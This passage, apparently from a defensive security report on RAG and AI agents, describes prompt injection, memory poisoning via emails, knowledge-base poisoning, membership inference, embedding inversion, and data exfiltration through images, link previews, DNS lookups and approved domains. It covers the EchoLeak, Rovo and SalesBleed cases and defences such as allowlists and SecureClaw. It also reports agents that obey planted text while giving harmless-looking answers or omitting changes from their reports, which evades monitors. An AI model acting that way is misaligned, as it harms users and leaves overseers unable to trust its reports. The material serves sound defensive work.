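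Because the late filter handles only a few candidates, it can check with the file server whether Dana may read each document now, so a revoked right stops working immediately. A sensible design for the support assistant combines the two filters. The database first searches only the chunks that Dana could read at the last update, and the application then checks her current rights to the few it returns. If the file server doesn't respond, the application should drop the chunk.

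Separate indexes suit the workshops, because no workshop needs another's job records. They are awkward inside a company, where employees belong to several groups and ten groups allow up to 1,023 combinations of membership. Searching one index per group and merging the results avoids building an index for each combination, but it doesn't handle a memo that its author shared with two named colleagues.

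### A two-user test

Testers can check all of this with two accounts in the test copy of the support assistant, one for Dana and one for Omar, who works in finance. They write a memo about an invented supplier with a debt of £8,140, give only Omar access to it and let the real indexing process pick it up.

| Step | Correct result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Omar asks how much the company owes the supplier | The assistant gives the figure and cites the memo | The memo never reached the index, so the other steps would prove nothing |
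| Dana asks the same question in the same words | No text, title or citation from the memo | The filter is missing, or both employees share a stored answer |
| The testers revoke Omar's access, and he asks again in a new conversation | The assistant retrieves nothing from the memo | The index has old permissions, or a cache supplied the answer |
| The testers give Dana access, and she asks again | The assistant gives the figure | Dana's search was broken, so her earlier result didn't show that the filter worked |
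| The testers delete the memo, and both ask again | Neither receives the figure | A copy remains in the index, a cache or the agent's memory |

Dana should ask soon after Omar and in identical words, because a cache may hold answers only briefly and match only exact questions. After revoking Omar's access, the testers should repeat the question at intervals and report how long he could still get the answer. They should also ask it in Omar's earlier conversation, which still contains the figure. The company has to decide whether to remove it from there.

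Besides reading the final answer, testers can check the retriever's log to see whether a forbidden chunk entered the context. They can also check citations, because a title such as "Redundancies at the Leeds warehouse" reveals the secret even if nobody can open the file. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, describes how to stop Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, from processing files with a confidentiality label. Citations, titles and files that users upload with their prompts can still leak information. Bertram also warns that labelling a file "Highly Confidential" doesn't create the rule that stops Copilot from processing it.

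An assistant can pass every step and still expose secrets if the original permissions are too generous. John (2026) reports in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but that security experts say this is often far too much. An employee might never find a badly protected folder by browsing, but an assistant can find it from a question about its subject. Testers should ask the owner of each sensitive folder who is supposed to read it, then compare that list with the real permissions.

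Since July 2026, a file that Copilot creates has inherited the highest sensitivity label among its sources, according to *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026). This prevents a confidential report from being created without a label, but a single sensitivity scale can't express every access rule. If a report combines a finance memo with a personnel file, only people who may read both should be able to open it. Both sources might be labeled "Highly Confidential", so the label alone doesn't exclude someone who may read only one.

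### What leaks without a document being shown

The existence of a document can itself be secret. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to learn whether a particular record is in the store. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical assistant whose answers reveal whether a patient's record is among its documents.

The paper defines the attack as a game. A challenger flips a fair coin to set b to 0 or 1, then picks a document d\* from the knowledge base D if b = 1 or from outside it if b = 0. The attacker submits a question q. The retriever R selects the chunks D_q = R(q, D; k), and the model G produces the answer y = G(q, D_q). Given q, y and d\*, the attacker guesses b. The system protects membership if every efficient attacker guesses correctly with a probability within δ of one half, where δ is negligible.

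Real attackers can ask more than the single question the game allows. If each answer lets an attacker guess correctly 55% of the time, and the errors are independent, the majority of 31 guesses will be right about 71% of the time. In *Riddle Me This!* (2025), Naseh and colleagues asked questions that could be answered only from the target document. They needed 30 ordinary-looking questions per document, which cost less than two cents.

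Filtering before retrieval prevents this attack for documents the user may not read, because the system produces the answer without them. Filtering after retrieval may still reveal that a hidden document matched. For example, if Dana normally sees five sources and one question returns four, she can infer that one was removed. The attack also remains possible wherever users are allowed to receive answers based on a collection but aren't allowed to know what it contains.

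Arzanipour and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the similarity scores before the retriever picks the k best. They state that this gives differential privacy, a guarantee that one document has little effect on the probability of any result. For two collections X and X′ that differ in one document, and any set of results S, the guarantee is:

Pr[R(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(X′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding noise to the scores doesn't achieve this if the retriever returns the documents themselves. Let S be the set of all results that contain d\*. If d\* is missing from X′, the probability on the right is zero, so δ must be at least as large as the chance of retrieving d\* from X. If a question retrieves d\* 90% of the time, δ must be at least 0.9, which makes the guarantee worthless. To satisfy the definition with a small δ, a system has to limit how much any one document can affect the answer. That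 could work for a question about what most patients report, but not for one that depends on a single repair note.

Embedding inversion recovers text from its embedding. The attacker needs the stored embeddings, perhaps from an unprotected database or a stolen backup, and usually the ability to run the same embedding model. Arzanipour and colleagues classify an attacker with this access as an "insider", who can inspect the system's components. An "observer" can only query the system, which is enough for membership inference. Both kinds are further classified as "aware" or "unaware", depending on whether the attacker already knows some of the documents or training data.

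In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues trained a model to guess a text from its embedding, then repeatedly correct the guess by comparing its embedding with the original. The method recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. Chunks are usually longer, which makes exact recovery harder, but exposing a name or diagnosis can do harm even if the rest of the passage isn't recovered. In 2025, Jha and colleagues translated embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one and inferred information about the documents, so keeping the model's name secret is weak protection.

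Companies should protect embeddings as strictly as the source text. Removing names before indexing reduces what an attacker can recover, but Bodea and colleagues point out that a retriever sometimes needs personal information to find the right chunk. A tester who can download the embeddings from an ordinary account has already found the fault and doesn't have to invert them.

### Who may write to the store

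Read permissions do not protect against false documents. Text injected through a ticket stops having an effect once the application clears the context, but a page planted in the internal wiki stays in the knowledge base and can affect later sessions and other users.

Arzanipour and colleagues define a poisoned knowledge base as D′ = D ∪ D_poi, where D is the original knowledge base and D_poi is the set of documents the attacker adds. The attack succeeds for a question q\* if the retriever returns at least one of the attacker's documents (R(q\*; D′) ∩ D_poi ≠ ∅). An attack can meet this definition even if the model ignores the retrieved document, so testers should separately measure whether the answer changes.

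In *PoisonedRAG* (2025), Zou and colleagues added five malicious texts per target question to a knowledge base of millions of texts and got the answer they had chosen 90% of the time. A large collection gives little protection because the planted texts compete only with the chunks closest to that question. If the retriever returns five chunks, all five might be planted texts.

Arzanipour and colleagues describe a defence that removes documents the retriever returns almost exclusively for a narrow set of questions. A legitimate note about a rare fault in one kettle model fits the same pattern, so the repair assistant could lose some of its most useful notes. Sending such documents to a person for review would be safer.

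An agent's memory is harder to control because the agent writes it. Many agents save notes about users and past tasks, then load them in later sessions. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) explains that agents save summaries of untrusted files and web pages, and cites evidence that agents treat retrieved memories as ground truth. An assistant can therefore save a customer's claim from a ticket and treat it as fact a month later.

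### A false memory planted by one email

In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (July 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether one email could plant such a memory. The attacker couldn't contact the agent in any other way or see how it responded. An attack counted as a full success only if the agent saved the false fact or preference, gave no sign of this in its visible reply, and behaved differently in a new session because of the memory.

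The benchmark had 108 cases covering risks such as financial loss and danger to health. Each placed one malicious email among ordinary ones on a real mail server. The researchers used 52 of the cases to train a small language model to write the malicious emails by practising against a stand-in agent. They tested it on the other 56. In foreground tests, the user asked the agent to process the mail. In background tests, the agent checked it on a schedule.

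| Agent and model | Full success, background | Full success, foreground | Full success when the user asked what the agent did | Memory written in that last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% | 67.9% |
| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 82.1% | 51.8% | 3.6% | 87.5% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% | 33.9% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% | 19.6% | 94.6% |

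Five simpler, handwritten attacks never fully succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. The 87.5% rate is based on 56 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 76 to 94%. Newer models may resist better. Moving the memory into a separate database didn't help, since the background rate with OpenClaw and GPT-5.4 was still 85.7%.

Asking the agent to report its actions made most attacks visible but often failed to prevent them. Sonnet 4.6 also left some changes out of its reports. Of the 19 false memories it saved in that test, 13 still achieved full success. The software that writes the memory should therefore notify the user directly instead of relying on the model's report.

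Existing defences did poorly. An input detector missed 91.6% of the malicious emails, and a monitor that reviewed the agent's whole activity missed 93.5% of attacks on OpenClaw and 40.4% of those on Claude Code SDK. A model trained to ignore instructions in outside content still saved the false memory in 49.1% of cases. That matches 53 of all 108 cases, which would include those used to train the attacker, so the rate on new cases might be lower.

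Antipov reports that OpenClaw's developers objected to the set-up. They recommend having a separate agent, without access to memory, files or commands, read untrusted mail and pass only a summary to the main agent. The researchers didn't test this arrangement. It would probably remove many planted instructions, but an accurate summary can still include a false statement, such as an email's claim that a supplier has changed its bank account. The developers also pointed to a public challenge in which thousands of emails failed to extract a secret from an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, but extracting a secret is a different goal from planting a memory.

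The experiment started with the email already in the inbox, so it doesn't show how many such emails a spam filter would stop. It also covered only agents with one user. Other work suggests that the damage could spread or appear later. In August 2026, researchers from Anthropic and EPFL, a Swiss university, showed that planted text can pass from agent to agent through files of saved instructions, according to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026). A one-paragraph warning cut the spread to almost zero. The warning is easy to add and worth using, though an attacker who knows it may find wording that gets past it.

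A planted memory can also stay inactive for a long time. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes one that sends out private data only when the user discusses a sensitive subject such as health or money. A test that ends after one harmless question would miss it. Promptfoo, which makes AI testing tools, reports on another experiment, GhostWriter, in which malicious emails and calendar entries entered the agent's memory 98% of the time on average, with an activation rate of 60%. Testers should therefore report separate rates for how often an agent stores malicious content and how often it later uses it.

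### Provenance, expiry and deletion

Some controls keep outside text away from the store. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a setting that lets administrators stop Copilot from using external or untrusted emails as source material. The setting was in preview in August 2026 and off by default. It would be too strict for the support assistant, which has to read text from customers.

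The assistant needs rules about what that text may become. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues recommend recording where each memory came from, asking the user to confirm sensitive changes, keeping outside content separate from memory, and logging every write. Ordinary software should record each memory's source, author and time, and the user's identity, because a misled model could enter "confirmed by Dana" for a claim that came from a stranger.

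The application can then enforce write permissions. For example, it might make a note derived from customer A's ticket available only in A's later tickets, and take company policy only from documents that named staff have approved. A summary should be trusted no more than its least trusted source, or an attacker's claim could gain authority just because the assistant rewrote it. Asking an employee to confirm changes works best for rare, important ones, such as a new address for refunds, and the employee should see the exact text and where it came from.

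Expiry limits how long a planted memory stays usable. Suppose customers ask the question that activates it at random times, on average once every 30 days. A memory that lasts 90 days has about a 95% chance of being used, while one that lasts seven days has about a 21% chance. Expiry also removes useful preferences, so a company might let unverified notes expire quickly and keep those that an employee has confirmed.

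Deleting a malicious ticket doesn't delete the memories, summaries, embeddings and stored answers that software made from it. Provenance records make it possible to trace these back to the ticket. To test for leftover data, testers can submit a ticket with a harmless false fact, let the assistant process it, and ask about the fact in a new session from another employee's account. They then delete the ticket and ask again. They ask once more after restoring the store from a backup, since an old backup can bring the false memory back.

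## How stolen data leaves the system

An outsider who gets the support assistant to look up customer B's record gains nothing until the record reaches a place the outsider can read. In the invented test with 200 malicious tickets, the database returned 24 records, but only six emails reached the outside address. Moving data out of a system to someone with no right to it is called exfiltration. A company can often block exfiltration even when it can't stop the model from following the ticket's instructions.

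### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent. The agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. The support assistant has all three, because it opens customer records, reads tickets from strangers, and sends email.

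This kind of theft requires untrusted content that delivers the attacker's instruction, private data that the attacker wants, and a way to send that data out. If the company removes any one of these, the theft fails even if the model is easily misled. An agent that reads tickets but can't open records has nothing worth stealing, and one that reads only the company's own approved documents never receives the attacker's text. An agent that can't send anything out may still fetch the wrong record, but the record stays inside the system.

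For most products, the outbound route is the easiest of the three to give up. A support assistant needs to read tickets and records, but it can still do its job if it can email only the customer who wrote the ticket. Willison lists 17 reports of such leaks between April 2023 and June 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q, and notes that vendors usually fixed them by closing the outbound route.

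Vendors can't do this for customers who combine tools themselves. A mail connector and a web browsing tool may each be reasonable alone, but an agent with both has the full trifecta. A single connector can also provide all three parts. GitHub's official MCP server could read bug reports from strangers, access private repositories and create pull requests that outsiders could see.

Data can be stolen even when the three capabilities are spread across separate conversations. If an agent saves a planted instruction to its memory on Monday and opens confidential files on Tuesday, its memory counts as untrusted content. To prevent theft, the company also has to remove one of the capabilities completely. A filter that blocks 40% of outgoing messages, as in the invented test, slows theft but doesn't prevent it.

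A malicious ticket could do harm without sending any data out, for example by making the assistant delete records, approve a refund or save a false memory. Removing access to private data doesn't prevent these harms, because an agent can delete a file it can't read. The trifecta also doesn't cover Dana reading the finance memo through a badly filtered search, since nobody planted any text and the memo never left the company.

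### Which component makes the request

A request that only fetches something can still send data, because whoever writes the web address can put text in it and the server that receives the request can record the whole address. A model can therefore leak a customer's name by putting it in an address that any component then opens. Willison calls the possible routes "almost limitless". Testers can manage them more easily by identifying which component makes the request, because that determines which log will show it and where to block it.

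| Outbound route | What makes the request | Why ordinary controls may miss it | Control that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image or link in an answer | The employee's browser or app | The agent's server sends nothing, and the request looks like normal browsing | The interface doesn't load images or show links to addresses the model wrote |
| Link preview in a chat | The chat service's servers | The request starts outside the company's network | No previews for messages the agent posts |
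| Web-fetching tool | The agent's server, or the model provider's | A tool that only reads pages seems harmless | The tool opens only addresses from the user or an approved list |
| Email or chat connector | The company's mail or chat service | The message comes from a trusted account | Software restricts the recipients |
| Name lookup | The company's name server | A web filter may block the connection only after the lookup has left | The name server doesn't pass on lookups for unapproved names |
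| Write to a shared place | A storage or code service | The data goes to an approved service, where the attacker reads it later | The agent writes only where every reader has a right to the data |

A browser loads an image as soon as the answer appears, while a link needs a click. According to Zenity's *Zero Click Attacks*, Johann Rehberger demonstrated the image route against a Bing agent in June 2023, and it was still relevant more than two years later. It survives partly because people like charts and pictures in answers. A company can keep its own charts by loading images only from a server it controls, as long as that server doesn't forward requests. Testers should open the agent's answers in the interface employees use, because if they only read the text through an API, no browser loads the image and they miss the leak.

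Data can also leave through name lookups, which are easier to overlook. Before a computer connects to a website, it looks up the site's numerical address through a name server. If the company's name server doesn't have the address, it queries others, and the query can reach a server run by the domain's owner. The owner then sees the requested name even if the company's firewall blocks the connection that follows. Testers who watch only web traffic would record the attempt as blocked, so they also need the name server's log.

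An agent can leak data by writing it to a shared place that the attacker can read, without contacting any unfamiliar server. For example, it might copy private code into a public pull request, which the attacker then opens in a browser. Software should check who can see the destination before the agent writes to it, and check again if someone later widens access to a folder the agent has already used.

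### Measuring leaks by network traffic

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) at eBay tested how often a leak is visible in the agent's answer. They built an agent around Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and ran everything on their own machines. They gave the agent a tool for making web requests and put a secret in its context. The user always asked for a summary of a web page.

The software fetched the page and added its title, description and text, including parts a visitor wouldn't normally see, to the context. The page contained an instruction to send the secret to a collection server. An attack counted as successful if any request reached that server, regardless of what the agent wrote to the user.

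Lan and colleagues placed the instruction in four different parts of the page. They supplied the page directly or through redirects, and asked for the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, and the agent contacted the collection server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). It never did so in 120 control runs with harmless pages.

In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer looked harmless. A tester who checked only the answers would have found about 21 leaks instead of 423 and reported a rate of 4% instead of 88%.

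Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable but harder to spot. The agent contacted the server in 238 of 240 runs when the page asked for the whole secret, and in 185 of 240 when it asked for pieces. The first request contained recognisable secret material in 96.7% of the whole-secret runs and 26.3% of the split-secret runs, so a filter that inspects each request separately has much less to detect when the secret is split. Lan and colleagues do not report how often all four pieces arrived, so the overall 88.1% counts runs in which the agent contacted the attacker's server, whether or not the whole secret was stolen.

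They also compared defences, with 30 runs each, on pages that asked for the whole secret in the body text.

| Defence | Agent tried to contact the server | A request arrived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the agent's instructions | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Markers around outside text | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and markers | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of approved domains | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
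| Filter for words typical of secrets | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |

The list of approved domains gives the clearest result, because the model followed the attacker's instructions every time and the software blocked every request. The test was easier for the filter for suspicious addresses than real use would be, because the filter checked for words typical of data theft and the test addresses seem to have contained one.

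The results for the last two filters are hard to accept. These filters check a request after the model has made it, so they shouldn't change how often the model tries. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking text when such monitoring is active, but they describe no way for it to detect the filter. They also suggest that the model sometimes encoded the secret, which would explain why the word filter triggered so rarely. But encoded secrets should have passed that filter, and none arrived. The software may have counted attempts differently in these tests.

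Lan and colleagues describe their success rates as a lower bound because the planted instructions were simple. That seems wrong for real products, because in their tests the secret was already in the context and the agent's own instructions were minimal. The model also dates from 2024, and current models resist blunt commands far better.

Users will probably still be unable to tell from an agent's answer that it has sent data to an attacker, because a capable model can obey the attacker and still finish the user's task, as in the tests by Lupinacci and colleagues. An interface that lists every tool call would reveal some of these leaks, but only to a user who reads the list and recognises that the destination address is wrong.

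### Three leaks in commercial products

Researchers have demonstrated the complete attack, from planted text to data on an outside server, in widely used products. These include Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using an employee's mail, files and chats; Rovo, Atlassian's assistant for Jira (which tracks tasks and tickets) and Confluence (an internal wiki); and Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records.

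*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the Aim Labs discoverers' account of the Copilot flaw. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes the Rovo flaw. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) and *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) describe the Salesforce flaws, which Zenity Labs found.

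| | EchoLeak (Copilot) | Rovo | SalesBleed (Agentforce) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | An email from anyone | A file that the user uploaded | A public form for sales enquiries |
| Data reached | Anything in Copilot's context, including mail, files and chats | Jira tickets, Confluence documents and data from connected services | Customer accounts, such as company names and deal sizes |
| Outbound route | An image request that a Microsoft Teams service passed on | A tool that opens web addresses | Images and Slack link previews, using name lookups |
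| Fix | Reported in January 2025, fixed by June | Reported on 23 May 2026, still open when PromptArmor published in August | Reported on 1 June 2026, data leak fixed in August, last Slack fix confirmed on 21 September |
| Real-world abuse | Demonstration only; Microsoft says no customers were affected | Demonstration only | Demonstration only; no known abuse |

All three attacks are often called "zero-click" because nobody has to click a malicious link. An employee still has to ask the assistant for something, and in the Rovo demonstration the victim also had to upload the malicious file. PromptArmor notes that the malicious text could arrive in other ways, such as through a support ticket.

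#### EchoLeak

The attacker's email stayed in the mailbox until an employee asked Copilot a question and the system retrieved the email. Ravia explains that the email covered many workplace subjects so that more questions would match one of its chunks. Microsoft's injection detector missed it because the instructions seemed to address the human recipient. Copilot was supposed to remove links to outside addresses, but it missed some less common link formats. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, so the researchers used an approved Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request. They could also stop Copilot from citing the email as a source.

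The discoverers' own accounts conflict on whether customers could have prevented the attack. Ravia writes that, to their knowledge, no administrator's setting could have stopped it. *EchoLeak*, a shorter question-and-answer page from Aim Labs, states that organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external email. If that is right, customers could have broken the attack chain themselves by removing the untrusted content. The setting that Asböck describes was still in preview in August 2026, so it isn't clear what customers could have switched on in 2025.

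Aim Labs was not aware of any affected customers. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that there were none, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that Microsoft said attackers did not access sensitive user data. Microsoft could check this better than Aim Labs because it runs the service and can search its logs, but outsiders can't repeat the search.

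Aim Labs and Willison also differ on detectors. Ravia calls the fault an "LLM scope violation", in which outside text makes the model use data that the text's sender shouldn't be able to access. Aim Labs sells a detector for these violations, which are a more specific signal than the hostile wording that EchoLeak avoided. Willison distrusts detectors in general, arguing that catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security. A company can act on both views by using a detector to raise alerts and blocking outbound requests to stop the theft.

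#### Rovo

Rovo's tool for opening search results accepted any web address, including one that the model had just put together from data in confidential tickets. Turning off web search for the whole organisation didn't prevent the leak, because that setting removed the search function but left this tool available. A user who returned to the conversation saw suggested ticket updates and no sign of the leak.

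Testers should therefore check what a setting does instead of relying on its name. After switching off web access, they can ask the agent to open a page on a server they control and look for the request in that server's log.

PromptArmor reports that Atlassian assigned a case number and thanked it, then sent nothing more for over two months. PromptArmor also found that Rovo displayed images from the model's answers, which may be another way for stolen data to leave the system.

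Atlassian did fix a different flaw, RovoBlast, which the security company Varonis published the same month. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that one click on a crafted link put the attacker's instruction into Rovo's chat. Rovo's research agent could then collect internal documents and post them on the open web, leaving records that resembled ordinary research. The RovoBlast fix doesn't show that Atlassian also repaired the tool PromptArmor tested. Varonis advises customers to disconnect unused services, keep legal, HR and finance documents out of Rovo's reach, and disable browsing agents that teams don't need.

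#### SalesBleed

Anyone could submit the sales enquiry form, and the entry went straight into the customer database. When an employee later had an agent process the entry, an instruction planted in it made the agent query other customers' accounts. Salesforce's Trusted URLs control removed links to unapproved addresses, but the researchers found a way around it.

Poireault describes stolen data leaving through domain name lookups, while 三村 describes it leaving through images and Slack previews. These are probably parts of the same process, since loading an image or a preview can trigger a domain name lookup.

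Poireault reports that Salesforce fixed the Trusted URLs bypass on 18 August and that this resolved the issues. 三村 reports that Zenity confirmed this fix on 19 August, but that two more fixes followed. These addressed the agent's ability to post phishing messages in a company's Slack channels, where colleagues might trust them because they came from an internal system. Zenity confirmed on 20 August that such posts identified the person behind them, and on 21 September that users had to approve the posts first. Blocking the data leak alone would not have prevented the phishing, because the messages did not have to leave the company.

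The lack of known abuse in these cases is only modest evidence that nobody exploited the flaws. A successful attack leaves a normal-looking answer and perhaps one unremarkable request in a log, so a victim would have little reason to investigate.

### When an approved service carries the data out

A destination allowlist names the places a component may contact and blocks everything else. A website can send the browser an allowlist for images in its content security policy, and a company can apply one to an agent's server by routing all the server's traffic through a proxy. In the *Silent Egress* test, the allowlist worked because the attacker's server was not on it. A real attacker would look for a listed service that forwards data elsewhere.

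The list of image sources that Ravia published for Copilot has 29 different entries, 11 of which cover every subdomain of a site. One entry allowed all SharePoint sites, including any an attacker might create, since Microsoft rents SharePoint to anyone. The researchers found a way to send data out through such a site, but the victim would have had to accept an invitation to it. Sending data out through Teams required no invitation. In both cases, the browser made requests only to Microsoft.

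An attacker can also gain control of an approved address. In September 2025, Noma Labs disclosed ForcedLeak, an earlier Agentforce flaw that could be exploited through the same kind of web form. Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025) explains that Salesforce's list of approved domains included an expired one that an attacker could acquire. Varonis points out that sending data there would not trigger an outbound alert.

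Salesforce responded by stopping agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, according to TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*. The company had deployed the fix by 8 September 2025. Less than nine months later, Zenity reported a way to bypass a control with the same purpose.

Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) announced three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot on 3 December 2026. They were found by the team that had found EchoLeak and now belongs to Cato Networks. Each attack began with an unread email. The data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). The image request reached the attacker's server through Bing (Nexo Causal, *ReLeak*, 2026). Bing was already on the list that Ravia published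 in 2025, so anyone reviewing that list after EchoLeak could have asked whether Bing, like Teams, would fetch an outside address.

AIAIAI.FYI also reports that a documented block on outbound traffic from a sandbox (an isolated environment) failed. Microsoft patched the flaws behind the three attacks between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no abuse. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the team as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection against such attacks, but the record supports the criticism, because the same team found other routes after Microsoft repaired the ones researchers had reported.

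Phishing filters may also struggle to catch a malicious incoming link on a trusted domain, because the site is genuine. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) describes SearchLeak, an attack that began with a link on a Microsoft domain.

#### Making an allowlist narrower

Before approving a service, a company should find out whether outsiders can read what the service receives and whether it forwards requests to addresses the caller supplies. The list of approved services is safe only if none of them exposes data to outsiders, either directly or by forwarding it through other services. A company can't judge this from a well-known domain name. Lan and colleagues add that attackers may break into an approved site, take over an abandoned subdomain, or use a page that redirects visitors to any address. A proxy therefore has to check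 every address in a redirect chain, not just the first.

If a service fails either test, the company can approve one account, folder or function instead of the whole domain. A proxy that sees only domain names can't enforce this, because the company's storage and the attacker's may share a domain. The connector has to set the account in its own code, where the model can't change it. The company should also check regularly that every domain on the list still belongs to the expected owner.

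Asking the user to approve every request is a weak substitute. Lan and colleagues argue that it removes much of an agent's benefit, and that users can't usually tell a legitimate request from a malicious one presented as a connection check. Approval works better for rare actions, such as the Slack posts, if the user can see the full message and its destination.

Restricting a tool's arguments limits how much data can leave through an approved service. Suppose the support assistant may contact the courier only with an eight-digit parcel number. Eight digits can hold at most log₂(10⁸), or about 27 bits. A 500-character customer record stored at eight bits per character has 4,000 bits, so sending it uncompressed would take around 150 calls, whereas a free-text field could carry it in one. A limit of three calls per ticket would make sending the record through parcel numbers impractical, and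 a check that the parcel belongs to the ticket would leave the model only one number to send.

Testers can set up two accounts at each approved service, one for the appliance company and one for an invented outsider. From the test copy, they send a canary to the outsider's account. If it arrives, the allowlist checks the domain but not the recipient. They should also have the service fetch a page from their own server, with the canary in the address, and look for it in both the web log and the name server's log. The company needs to repeat these checks whenever the service or the allowlist changes, because a new preview or import feature can open a route through an address it approved years ago.

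## Designs that limit what a misled agent can do

An agent that reads text from strangers will sometimes follow instructions in it, even with a well-trained model and good detectors. A company can still make some harmful actions impossible, whatever the model writes, by having other software block them. This works only if the blocking software does, so testers need to check that software directly.

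### Rights that last for one task

Least privilege means giving each component only the rights it needs for its current task. Companies often grant an agent's rights when they install it, so those rights have to cover every task it might do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised. Misuse of an agent's rights can also do more harm than before. Acharya and Gupta cite a study in which tools that change something in the outside world rose from 27% to 65% of all MCP tools between November 2024 and February 2026.

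*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a narrower kind of permission. Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. Each one names a tool, the effect it may have, where each sensitive argument must come from and how many times the agent may use it. If the user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill, the permission covers one payment of $100 to that recipient. An injection that changes only the recipient fails, and so does a second payment, though a simple list of permitted tools would allow both.

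The support assistant doesn't need a model to write this list, because the ticket's record already identifies the customer. When Dana opens customer A's ticket, the application can issue a token that lets the assistant read A's record and prepare one email to A's registered address. The token might expire after 30 minutes. Expiry limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, and it prevents the agent from using the same token next week to follow an instruction saved in its memory. It does little against the malicious ticket itself, which takes effect while the token is valid.

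*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a June 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this approach adaptive least privilege. The brief treats it as promising but still a research question, because it could make agents less convenient for recurring jobs such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day.

### Checking the exact request

Software outside the model has to check these rights on every call and make sure that nothing changes between the check and the action. If the application approves an email to customer A but the agent's software can still replace the address before sending, the email could go to someone the application didn't approve.

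Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, close this gap by tying each approval to one exact request. The agent proposes an action, and a gateway adds the user's identity and the session. The full request is ρ = (intent, caller, session, inputs, context). The gateway writes ρ in a fixed format, Canon(ρ), and computes

h = HMAC(k, Canon(ρ))

where k is a secret key that the agent never receives. HMAC produces a keyed fingerprint, so any change to the request gives a different h. A policy engine approves or rejects that fingerprint. Finally, an executor, the only component that can reach the mail service, recomputes h from the request it is about to carry out. It refuses if the values differ, or if the approval is old or already used.

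Ma and Schmid tested the executor by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent. They forged approvals, changed recipients, replayed old requests and mixed up sessions. The executor rejected all 25 attacks and accepted all four legitimate requests. Testers need to try both attacks and legitimate requests, since an executor that rejected everything would also have stopped the 25 attacks.

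On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while reading planted instructions, SecureClaw reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o mini from 31.5% to 0.64%, or 4 of 629. Without planted instructions, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. In the four successful attacks, the executor worked as designed but the policy was too broad. In one, the agent applied a permitted action to the wrong object.

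The gateway can also keep private data away from the model. The model receives a reference number and a short summary, and the executor inserts the real data after its checks. In a small test with 24 attacked tasks, messages between agents leaked private data in five tasks without the reference numbers and in none with them. The support assistant could use this method to send a return label without seeing the customer's home address, as long as the summary left it out.

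### Isolated execution

An agent that runs new code or opens unfamiliar files needs a restricted environment, because checks on a call's arguments aren't enough. A cautious design starts a fresh container for each task, provides only the files the task needs, withholds credentials and network access, and deletes the container afterwards. The platform in IBM's tests lacked several of these restrictions.

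The Frontier Model Forum points out that an injection that might do little damage in a tight sandbox could steal data from an agent with stored credentials and broad file access. It also mentions a "logged out" mode that lets an agent browse without the user's accounts.

Isolation doesn't prevent misuse of a tool that the task needs. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give the example of a sandbox that permits email, where an injected instruction can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message. A container would not have stopped the support assistant's most serious fault, emailing one customer's record to another, because that involves no unfamiliar code.

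### Separating the reader from the planner: CaMeL

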